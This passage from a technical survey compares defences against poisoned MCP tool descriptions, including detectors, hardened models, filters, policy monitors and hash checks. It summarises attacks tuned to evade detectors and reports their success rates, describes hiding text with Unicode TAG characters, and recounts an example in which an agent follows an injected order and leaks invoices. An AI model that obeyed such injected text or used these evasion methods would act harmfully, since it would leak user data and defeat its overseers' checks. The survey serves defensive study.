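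On MCPTox, Firewall reduced GRAFT's success rate on Qwen3.8-27B from 88.0% to 64.0%, somewhat more than the five detectors did together. It reduced PISmith-Nano's success rate much more, from 60.0% to 8.0%. However, AttackMove still succeeded in 56.0% of tasks with Firewall, compared with 36.0% with the detectors.

The user's request should help most when it contains something to compare with the call, and the results fit this. On MSB, where requests don't specify the value, Firewall had no effect on GRAFT. On MCP-SafetyBench, it lowered GRAFT's success rate only from 100% to 88.9%. Firewall's false-positive rate on MCPTox was 5.5%, higher than that of any single detector the team kept in its tests.

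Dai and colleagues also compare two attacks that tried to put the same sensitive folder into a tool call. When the tool description contained an order to use that folder, Firewall restored the file the user had asked for. When GRAFT presented the folder as the normal setting, Firewall left it in the call. Both calls were equally wrong, and Firewall had the user's request each time. Having the request is therefore not enough if the filter also accepts the tool's documentation as a reason to override it.

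This is the clearest sign that filters and agents can share a weakness. Both use a description that the attacker wrote to decide whether a call is legitimate. A filter with an independent copy of the documentation, such as an earlier approved version, would not have to rely on the attacker's version.

The team then combined the detectors and Firewall with the sandwich defence and MELON. The sandwich defence repeats the user's request after untrusted text, and MELON reruns the agent without the user's request to check whether it makes the same call. GRAFT still succeeded in 50.7% of MCPTox tasks, while the templates and PISmith-4o failed every time. If the four layers had failed independently, GRAFT would have succeeded in about 47.7% of tasks.

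All six methods that still got through the combined defences on MCPTox succeeded more often than they would have if the layers failed independently, by between about one and seven percentage points. AttackMove, for example, succeeded in 25.3% of tasks, against a prediction of about 20.4%. The layers' failures are therefore slightly correlated. These results don't involve a hardened model, but they are a reason not to estimate the strength of a combined system by multiplying published failure rates.

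### Attacks on the choice of tool

GRAFT mainly changes what the agent puts into a call. An attacker can also try to make the agent choose a malicious tool over a legitimate one that does the same job. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests one such attack, ToolHijacker, against both detectors and trained models. ToolHijacker's descriptions closely match the user's task and present the tool as well suited to it. They contain no separate instruction and are about as long as legitimate ones.

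The team added one malicious tool to each of two libraries, one with 199 benign tools and the other, based on ToolBench, with 9,650. A search program first narrows the library to five candidates for each request, and the agent's model then picks one. The team used seven tasks per library and wrote 100 versions of each request. Eight models without special defences chose ToolHijacker's tool between 70% and 100% of the time. When the description contained just an order to select the tool, GPT-4o chose it only 4% of the time in the smaller library and 27% in the larger, partly because such a description is unlikely to be among the five candidates.

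For the hardened models, Shi, Yuan and colleagues used SecAlign and StruQ. SecAlign is the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, and StruQ is an earlier method that trains a model to take instructions only from a protected part of its input. The table gives the ranges over two versions of the attack, one that optimises whole sentences and one that optimises individual tokens.

| Trained model | Attack success, 199 tools | Attack success, 9,650 tools |
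|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 98.3–99.7% | 92.7–95.1% |
| SecAlign | 88.7–96.7% | 87.4–90.4% |

With SecAlign, the agent chose a correct tool in at most 11.6% of attacked requests. Both methods train a model not to follow injected instructions, but ToolHijacker doesn't use any. It only makes one tool look like the best choice, as any tool description is supposed to do.

The detectors did no better. One, an early form of the known-answer detection that DataSentinel later refined, missed all 28 malicious descriptions, seven for each combination of library and attack version. This might be expected, since the descriptions contained no competing instruction.

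The other detectors measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text with tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>*, it is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Fluent advertising does not raise perplexity the way a string of odd tokens does. Perplexity measured over whole descriptions caught one of the 28. Measuring it over windows of five or ten tokens, so that a small odd passage would stand out, caught six. Five of these came from the version that optimises individual tokens, which makes the text less natural. In the larger library, the windowed check found two malicious descriptions but also flagged 2.99% of benign tools, nearly 290 false alarms.

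Seven descriptions per test is a very small sample. A detector that misses all seven could still have a true detection rate of up to 35%, and one more detection changes the published rate by 14 points. The results for the trained models come from 700 requests per library, but these also depend on the same seven malicious descriptions for each version of the attack. The conference version, *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (NDSS 2026), adds DataSentinel to the detectors tested.

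The models are now old, and none of the defences was trained on attacks against tool choice. *SEAL* (2026) tests a more recent tool-poisoning attack against known-answer detection, perplexity, a tool that audits descriptions, and SecAlign. The attack evades the perplexity check, which is unsurprising because the method that writes it penalises unnatural wording. It also still succeeds against SecAlign, and *SEAL* suggests that the model has trouble resisting a malicious tool choice when the description ties that choice to the user's task.

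## Tests by attackers who know the defence

Dai and colleagues did not retune GRAFT to beat their hardened model, and many of the other results above also come from attacks that nobody had tried on the defence beforehand. Adaptive attackers, who can test their attacks on a defence and revise them, defeat many defences that stop nearly all fixed attacks.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

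A fixed test reports an average over the attacks in it. But someone who publishes a poisoned tool needs only one description, and will choose the one that works best. Let *s*(*a*) be the share of cases in which attack *a* succeeds against the defended agent. If *A* is the test set and *B* is everything the attacker is able to try, the two tests measure:

$$\text{fixed: } \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s(a) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } \max_{a \in B} s(a)$$

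The maximum attack success rate can be near 100% even when the average is near zero. Simply making more attempts also helps an attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, an automated attacker's first attempts succeeded at most 1% of the time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

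Fixed tests also favour a defence whose developers trained it on similar attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on injections from its own attack programs. Attacks tuned to Gemini 2.0, tested in 1,799 prompts, succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the team tuned new attacks to Gemini 2.5, the best one worked in 94.6% of cases in a calendar scenario. An attacker would care about this second figure, though it isn't directly comparable with the 18%, which is an average over five tools rather than the best result in one scenario.

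### What the attacker can query

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; since published at USENIX Security 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. The attacker may have a model's weights, see only its scores, or see only its final answers.

A detector helps attackers most when it is public. Anyone can download Protect AI's detector or Prompt Guard and test tool descriptions on it without limit, without its maker or users noticing. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) needed about half an hour on one Nvidia A100 processor to tune each attack.

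With a hosted agent model, every trial goes through the provider, which can limit requests and look for accounts that keep submitting slight variations of one tool description. These controls make an attack harder, but some attacks need few trials. The 94.6% attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries, and Shi, Lin and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10.

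This advantage comes from hosting, not from hardening. Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can study it as freely as Prompt Guard, while the vendor of a scanner that runs only on its own servers can limit and log requests. An attacker can also avoid querying the hosted model by tuning the text on an open one, though the attack may not transfer.

Zhan and colleagues, the Gemini team, and Nasr and colleagues mostly placed their attacks in documents, emails or tool results, so applying their findings to tool metadata is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for detectors, which process text the same way wherever it came from, but less safe for agent models, which may be trained to treat tool metadata differently from those other sources.

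Zhan and colleagues tuned each attack to one known user request, whereas an attacker who poisons a tool description has to write for requests that nobody has made yet. The Gemini tests are closer to a real attack of this kind, because a single text had to work across 500 conversations that the team hadn't used for tuning, but the user's last request was always of the same kind.

### Detectors

Zhan and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector on 100 InjecAgent cases, with two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, as the agents. The detector flagged 61% of the original injections. After the team tuned the injections to beat both the detector and the agent, the detector flagged 1% of those aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama. A second detector, a language model acting as a judge, flagged 34% of the original injections for Vicuna and 72% for Llama, but none of the tuned ones.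 With either detector in place, more than half of the tuned attacks succeeded.

Tuning also makes an attack more effective against an agent with no defence, so part of that success is unrelated to the detector. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison on 16 AgentDojo tasks, tuned attacks succeeded in nine with no defence and in five with the language-model judge. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a detector can stop some attacks even when attackers target it directly.

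Nasr and colleagues tested four trained detectors and gave the attacker the detector's score and verdict after each trial. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Keeping the weights private was not enough to protect Model Armor, which is proprietary. Hiding the scores as well would give the attacker less information.

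Many of the successful texts were not openly hostile. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector couldn't flag them out of context without wrongly flagging benign text far more often. They also found that stacking several detectors didn't stop their attacks. This is compatible with the results in which descriptions tuned to evade Prompt Guard often failed against Snyk's scanner, because those descriptions were tuned against only one detector. An attacker who can query all the detectors can tune the text against the whole set.

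Defences that rely on a secret did no better. DataSentinel failed in every case, although the attacker didn't know its key. Knowing the defence helped attackers against MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when they knew exactly how it worked.

A detector's protection also depends on how much of the task the user leaves unspecified. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. Adaptive attacks got past it 28% of the time overall, and 64% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. Poisoned descriptions also tended to succeed more often on the benchmarks whose requests left a tool's input unspecified.

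### Trained models

The hardened models in these studies did as badly as the detectors. The table shows attack success rates.

| Trained model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned by Zhan and colleagues | 12% | over 50% |
| Meta-SecAlign, tested by Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5, tested by Shi, Lin and colleagues | 18% | 0–94.6%, depending on method and scenario |

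The Vicuna result is weak evidence about hardening in general, because the team fine-tuned the model on only 215 examples. Meta-SecAlign is a more serious attempt. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on AgentDojo and succeeded about twice as often as its developers had with an adaptive attack on a simpler test, so a developer's own adaptive test can also overstate protection.

Training made Gemini harder to attack, even for an adaptive attacker. Averaged over three attack methods and two scenarios, the success rate fell from 89.4% on Gemini 2.0 to 42.1% on Gemini 2.5. The improvement was uneven. The success rate of a method that adds strings of odd tokens fell to 4.2% in the email scenario and to zero in the calendar scenario. The best of the methods that write ordinary language still succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. Google had used the email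 tool in training and held back the calendar tool, which may explain part of that difference.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. The classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when new attacks were generated against them throughout training, and only to the kinds of attack used in that training. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red follows this approach more closely than Meta-SecAlign's does. But AttackMove still worked well on GPT-5.6-Luna, which has probably had OpenAI's training, after Dai and colleagues tuned the attack to that model.

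People can find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios.

### Checking the response instead of the text

Google also tested several defences around Gemini 2.0 with a calendar invitation meant to make the agent leak a passport number. The table gives the best result from three attack methods. The first column of figures is for attacks tuned to the undefended model and the second for attacks tuned to the defence.

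| Defence | Old attacks | Attacks tuned to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter on the invitation | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini reviews the invitation and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Separate model reviews the invitation and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning not to reveal private data, placed after the invitation | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Separate model reviews the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

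An attacker can use either kind of attack, so the higher figure in each row is the better measure of a defence. Reusing an old attack succeeds against the third defence 68.2% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the other kind. Shi, Lin and colleagues suspect that some defences are easy to beat but give the attacker's program poor feedback for tuning.

Only the last two defences withstood the attacks. The reviewer in the bottom row never receives the attacker's text, so the attacker can affect it only through the agent's response. The Firewall filter, by contrast, also reads the attacker's tool description.

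The test was also easy for this reviewer because the user had asked for a summary, while the attack made the agent write private data into a calendar entry. If a poisoned description had only changed one value in an otherwise correct tool call, the reviewer would have had much less evidence of an attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues concede that the warning and the classifiers may be overfitted to this simple setting.

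The team also added the warning to the hardened Gemini 2.5. The attack method that had succeeded 94.6% of the time against the model alone then succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. Most of the protection came from the warning, but its drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share their data.

### Poisoned descriptions tuned to avoid detection

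Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive test on tool metadata in *MCP-ITP*. They used 548 MCPTox cases in which the attacker wants the agent to misuse a legitimate tool without calling the poisoned one. They tuned the tool descriptions with Qwen3-32B as the agent and Qwen3-8B as the detector, then tested them on nine models, three of them with reasoning both on and off.

| Agent model | Handwritten descriptions | Tuned descriptions |
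|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 9.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 8.0% | 16.5% |
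| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 4.3% | 7.4% |

The average rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. The highest rates were on OpenAI models that were not used in the tuning, so limiting queries to those models would not have prevented the attack. On DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the tuned descriptions were hardly more effective than the handwritten ones. All the models are now old, and Li and colleagues ran each test only once.

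Li and colleagues measured detection with two methods, AI-Infra-Guard and one they call Oracle, each running on a language model. With o1-mini, AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the handwritten descriptions and 1.0% of the tuned ones, while Oracle flagged 77.4% and 31.4%. With Qwen3-14B, AI-Infra-Guard flagged 0.3% of the tuned descriptions and Oracle flagged 22.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models catch more of the tuned descriptions. In Dai and colleagues' MCPTox tests, Prompt Guard caught about half of the poisoned descriptions.

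Li and colleagues don't report how many attacks both passed a detector and worked, but the separate rates for passing and working limit what that number could be. If Oracle screens descriptions for an o1-mini agent, at most about 23% of the handwritten attacks could do both. For the tuned attacks, the share is between about 52% and 69%, so tuning at least doubled the attacker's chances against this pair of defences.

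### Repairing each defence

A detector is easier to repair than a hardened agent model after an attack gets through. Its maintainer can add the attack and some variations to the training data, retrain a small model and check the false-positive rate on benign descriptions. The agent behaves as before unless the detector flags something new. Clients that scan a description only when it changes would have to rescan every installed tool, because their stored results come from the old detector.

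Repairing an agent model takes more work than repairing a detector. For Gemini 2.5, Google had to generate varied conversations, successful attacks on them and correct responses, and users got the improvement only with a new model. The developer must also check that the repair hasn't made the model worse at anything else. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public chatbot leaderboard, but such a ranking might not reveal a loss of tool-use utility. MMLU scores did not reveal one in Dai and colleagues' DPO model. Anyone who deploys a closed model can only wait for a new version or switch to another model, and must then test the agent again.

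Fast repair is less useful if the attacker can adapt just as fast. An attacker can download a new public detector on the day of its release and start tuning attacks against it. Adding the latest attack to a detector's training data may stop little beyond that attack. Retraining the agent's model could protect more broadly, since the DPO training also made nine attack methods that it had not covered less effective. None of these studies measured how long either kind of repair lasts against an attacker who keeps adapting.

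### Limits on the agent's actions

Developers can also limit the damage when an attack gets past both defences. A program outside the model checks each tool call against fixed rules and blocks any call they don't allow. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent work in roughly this way. A poisoned description can't change the rules, even if it misleads the model.

*guardscope* (2026), a study of such controls, counts only one published adaptive test of a monitor based on written policies. That work, from June 2026, argues that such monitors apply established principles of computer security, such as checking every action and granting only the privileges a task needs. It also warns that their developers had tested them only on fixed attacks, which had made other defences look strong too. In that work's test on AgentDojo, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive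 attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the adaptive attack used a single template, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* found a similar result for a different problem, the leaking of secrets from system prompts. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and only hard-coded rules applied to the model's output prevented leaks.

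A simpler limit is to give the agent only the tools that its task needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares AgentDojo's published results for GPT-4o. When a language model chose the tools in advance, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of clean tasks, about as many as with no defence. With a trained detector, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time, but the agent completed only 42.1% of clean tasks. The attacks were fixed and appeared in tool results. If the tool descriptions were poisoned, the model choosing the tools would presumably read them too.

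Rules must also allow the calls users need, and *guardscope* cites several attacks in which an agent did harm while staying within its authority. A rule that confines the file-reading tool to the project folder would stop the agent from reading the prankster's welcome note if the note were stored elsewhere, but not from following a false specification to the wrong report in the same folder.

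## Delay, cost and experience in deployed systems

A detector adds delay whenever it checks a new tool description, while most of the extra work for a hardened model happens earlier, in training. A client that rescans a description only when its hash changes avoids most of the detector's delay. Even without stored results, the delay would come once per session, not with every request, because the agents in all twelve of Shaikh and Montaruli's set-ups fetch the tool list at most once per session.

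### Measured times

Chennabasappa and colleagues timed Prompt Guard 2 on texts of 512 tokens, or nearly 400 English words, using an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor. The 22-million-parameter version took 19.3 milliseconds per text and the 86-million-parameter version took 92.4. The detectors compared in *Passing the Test You Trained On* accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at once, so a 2,000-token description would need four passes through some and one through others.

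Simpler detectors can run on a laptop instead of a data-centre processor. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents one that combines word vectors with a support vector classifier. On a 16-core Apple laptop, it took an average of 0.90 to 2.89 milliseconds for texts of 100 to 500 words. Its developers built it for emails, so it might be less accurate on tool descriptions, though it would be just as fast.

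Language-model judges are much slower than rules or trained detectors. On a test set that included tool descriptions, Xing and colleagues measured 1.8 milliseconds per item for MCP-Guard's rules, 55 for its trained detector and 788 for GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three other scanners they timed, all using GPT-4o-mini, took 0.6 to 6.2 seconds per item, so a scanner's design can affect its speed as much as the model it uses.

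*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports times of 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt for newer judges. The extra time improved accuracy only slightly, as measured by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. GPT-5.1 took about 4 seconds and scored 0.871, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite took 1.5 seconds and scored 0.844.

### The delay for 40 tools

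If a check takes *t* seconds per description and the client can run *p* checks at once, the total for *n* descriptions is roughly:

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{n}{p} \right\rceil t$$

The brackets mean that the result of the division is rounded up to a whole number. The table applies the formula to 40 tools, using the measured times.

| Check | One by one | Ten at a time | 39 from cache, one changed |
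|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard's rules | 0.07 s | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.77 s | 0.08 s | 0.02 s |
| MCP-Guard's trained detector | 2.2 s | 0.22 s | 0.06 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 3.7 s | 0.37 s | 0.09 s |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 31.5 s | 3.2 s | 0.8 s |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 160 s | 16 s | 4 s |

The times for ten at once are optimistic, because each batch of calls to a hosted judge takes as long as its slowest call, and ten copies of a detector on one processor slow each other down. If no description has changed, the client only has to compute 40 hashes, which takes an ordinary computer well under a millisecond.

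Few users would wait half a minute for a judge to check 40 tools every time they opened an application, but many would accept that wait once, when they install the tools. With a small detector, the delay is hardly noticeable even without a cache. Shaikh and Montaruli say scanning would add negligible delay to the start of a session, which is plausible for the fixed checks they propose, though they didn't time it.

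Scanners can also save time by calling the judge only when needed. The full MCP-Guard pipeline with GPT-4o-mini averaged 506 milliseconds per item, compared with 788 for the judge alone. The timings imply that the judge processed about 58% of the items, presumably because the earlier stages had already rejected most of the attacks.

That saving would disappear in ordinary use. Attacks made up 41% of the test set, but almost all real descriptions are benign and would pass through all three stages. Each would take about 845 milliseconds, longer than the judge takes alone.

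*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) describes a method that could work better on benign text. A predictor first estimates which detectors will handle a text correctly, and the system calls the judge only if the cheaper detectors seem inadequate. The method averaged 0.88 seconds per request and was more accurate than having the judge check everything.

### Checks that a cache can't speed up

A detector's stored result can be reused only if it depends on the description alone. A filter that also uses the user's request, such as Firewall, has to run again for each request or tool call. Caching doesn't help much with tool results either, because they usually differ each time.

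In a task with 20 tool calls, checking every result with GPT-4o-mini would add about 16 seconds, and checking them with the smaller Prompt Guard would add 0.4 seconds if each result fits in one pass. A hardened model needs no separate check because it processes the results anyway. So hardening saves almost no time on tool descriptions that seldom change, but it can save a lot on tool results and on any check that depends on the user's request.

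### The cost of computing

Training Meta-SecAlign-70B took seven hours on eight H200 processors, or 56 processor-hours. In 56 hours, one A100 running the larger Prompt Guard could check about 2.2 million descriptions of 512 tokens each. The comparison slightly favours hardening, because the H200 is newer and faster than the A100.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who all use the same 40 tools and each run ten sessions a day. Without a cache, a detector would scan every tool in every session, which is 400,000 scans a day, and the total would pass 2.2 million in less than six days. A shared cache would reduce this to 40 scans, so a detector with a cache needs far less computing than hardening a large model.

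To harden a model, the developer has to pay for computing, prepare training data and retest the model. If the hardened model chooses tools less well, as Dai and colleagues' DPO model did, the user has to wait for at least one more model call after each wrong choice, which probably takes longer than a scan by a small detector.

### How often servers change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the official public MCP registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1% of those had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. The servers that changed made up 21% of the registry.

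In these figures, "description" means the registry's short summary of the whole server. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, which are the text that agents process, so Kraishan could not measure how often they change. The closest available figure is that the summary had been rewritten for 36.4% of servers with several versions. Tool descriptions could change more or less often than that, and an outside server can change them without publishing a new version.

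Rescanning after these changes would take little time. Kraishan counted 16,627 of them in just under a year, an average of 1.9 for each server with several versions. A user with ten such servers would see about 19 changes. If each one required rescanning four tools, GPT-4o-mini would need about a minute a year. Even if tool descriptions changed ten times as often, the delay would be small.

Among the servers that changed, half first changed on the day they were published and three-quarters within a week. Kraishan concludes that a typical user's review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That doesn't follow, because these times are measured from publication and many users install the server later. The early changes may just be developers correcting new listings.

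The median gap between changed versions was one day, so a client that rescanned weekly could miss a change for several days. Comparing hashes whenever the client fetches the tool list avoids this problem with almost no overhead.

Kraishan also found 370 servers that kept their name but moved to a different network host. He thinks most of these were routine migrations. A hash of the tool descriptions would not reveal such a move if the new host supplied the same text, so a client should store the server's address with the hash and ask the user again if the address changes.

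### How many descriptions are poisoned

Registry studies have found almost no overt tool poisoning. Kraishan searched tool definitions for four kinds of wording: orders to override earlier instructions, orders to hide actions from the user, orders to read credential files, and commands inside emphasis tags. He found no matches in the 14,353 servers whose code he fetched. From this he calculates, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.027% of servers contain overt poisoning.

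That limit is probably too low. The check works only on tool definitions, and Kraishan's program recovered them from 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it fetched. Applying the same formula to 4,238 repositories gives an upper limit of 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. An outside server may also send clients something different from its published code.

In an earlier study, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) found a few suspicious cases. They collected servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and extracted tools from about 31,000 servers in four of those registries. They then searched the tool descriptions for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for attention-grabbing labels.

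The search found six suspicious cases on mcp.so, one of the largest registries. Four were demonstrations of the attack. The other two seem to have been legitimate tools that directed the model to another tool by name, which can cause errors when several servers offer tools with the same name. One of these, a tool for listing emails, used an emphasis tag to direct the model to call a second tool that marks emails as handled. Across all four registries, 18 servers (0.06%) were suspicious, and Li and Gao identify most of them as demonstrations.

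Earlier examples assumed that one description in a hundred is poisoned. That rate is therefore much too high for overt commands in public registries, and nearly all of a detector's alerts would be false. These studies give no base rate for specification-style payloads, because a false statement about a parameter contains none of the wording that either team searched for.

At these rates, staff time is the largest cost for a registry that scans its listings. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions. The smaller Prompt Guard could check them all in about 22 minutes on one A100, if each fits in one pass. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of them and a reviewer needed five minutes for each, review would take about 58 hours. The GPT-4o-mini judge would take 15 hours to check all the definitions one at a time, so it could save time overall if it cut false alarms by about a third. However, adding a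 judge increased false alarms in Xing and colleagues' tests.

A low rate in the registry also doesn't mean that every user's risk is low. An attacker can target a particular company or take over a trusted server. Li and Gao found 516 listings that an outsider could have taken over because the owners had deleted or renamed their accounts. A description scanned before such a takeover would pass, which is another reason to compare hashes later.

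### An approved tool that turns malicious

In June, Microsoft's incident response team published an example of how such an attack could affect a finance department (Microsoft, 2026). In the example, a company builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent has access to a list of approved suppliers, email and a third-party MCP server that checks bank details. The person responsible for the service approves the server, but no one reviews its security separately.

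The server's developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. In the new description, the developer instructs the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in its next call, supposedly as part of a fraud check. When an analyst asks an ordinary question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary to the attacker. The server returns a plausible answer, and under default settings there may be no alert.

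Microsoft says attackers used such techniques in 2026 against a growing range of company agents. It gives no number of incidents and names no affected organisation, so its account helps explain the risk but does not show how common the attacks are. Microsoft also sells several of the products it recommends.

This is a rug pull, so a scan at installation would have missed it, but a hash check would have detected the changed description and prompted a new scan. A hardened model might have refused the instruction, since an analyst's question about one supplier gives no reason to send a summary of 30 invoices to an outside service.

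Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool description before they take effect, just like changes to the agent's system prompt. It also recommends scanning descriptions for imperative language with its detector, Prompt Shields. That could catch the invoice order, but honest descriptions also contain imperative language.

#### Text missing from the approval screen

Human review works only if the reviewer can read everything that reaches the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) showed in a July 2026 test that some text can reach the model without appearing on the screen where a user approves a tool.

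The test used a simulated approval screen and did not check whether any model would obey the hidden text. No model obeyed such text in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments. Rashidi proposes that clients either mark characters they can't display or refuse descriptions that contain them.

Rashidi also confirmed that the protocol doesn't require a new approval when a tool's definition changes.

### Results with and without added safeguards

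A company choosing a model needs to know how much of the model's resistance to injection comes from training and how much from filters or warnings around it. Google separated the two by running its calendar test of Gemini 2.5 with and without an added warning, but the attack was not in tool metadata.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested poisoned descriptions, but the provider's filter may explain much of the low attack success rate against Claude Fable 5. A company that uses the same model through another service, with a different filter or none, can't assume the same result.

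The most useful test would give a model the same poisoned descriptions with the provider's safeguards on and off, and measure how many ordinary tasks it completed each time. Usually only the developer can run this test on a closed model.

### Who accepts responsibility

The organisations that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's five reports assign responsibility to different parties:

| Software | Subject of the report | Response |
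|---|---|---|
| LangChain | No check that tool data is authentic | The library should pass the data on unchanged |
| LangChain | Inputs for MCP tools bypass a check against the tool's schema | The software works as intended |
| AutoGen, from Microsoft | A tool's schema can change | The documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| MCP software kit | A server can change an approved description | The host application should review tool calls |
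| Haystack, from deepset | Poisoned tool descriptions | Users should vet outside servers |

Deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the MCP specification leaves security to each implementation, and that no model provider guarantees resistance to injection in its service agreement. They conclude that no one in the chain accepts responsibility.

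Li and Gao had a similar experience with a different problem. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other one. Cursor acknowledged the problem but classified it as a functional issue. A hardened model can't prevent this error, because the client runs the wrong tool after the model has chosen the right one. Li and Gao also reported exposed credentials to mcp.so and received no reply, although nearly all the credentials were gone when they checked again.

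The framework developers have a reasonable case. LangChain had about 126 million monthly downloads in May 2026, and programmers use it for many purposes. If it blocked descriptions by default, even a low false-positive rate would break many working applications. The company that builds an application also knows better than they do which servers it trusts.

That argument is much weaker against a hash check, which alerts only when a description's text changes and doesn't have to classify the description as malicious or benign. A framework could offer the check as an option and let each application handle changes in its own way. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does this.

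Microsoft's advice to customers also conflicts with its reply about AutoGen. Its incident response team tells them to treat every MCP server as part of their supply chain, review its tool descriptions and check them again when they change. In the reply about AutoGen, Microsoft instead assumes that the servers are already trustworthy. The two statements concern different products, but a company that uses AutoGen would have to add the recommended checks itself.
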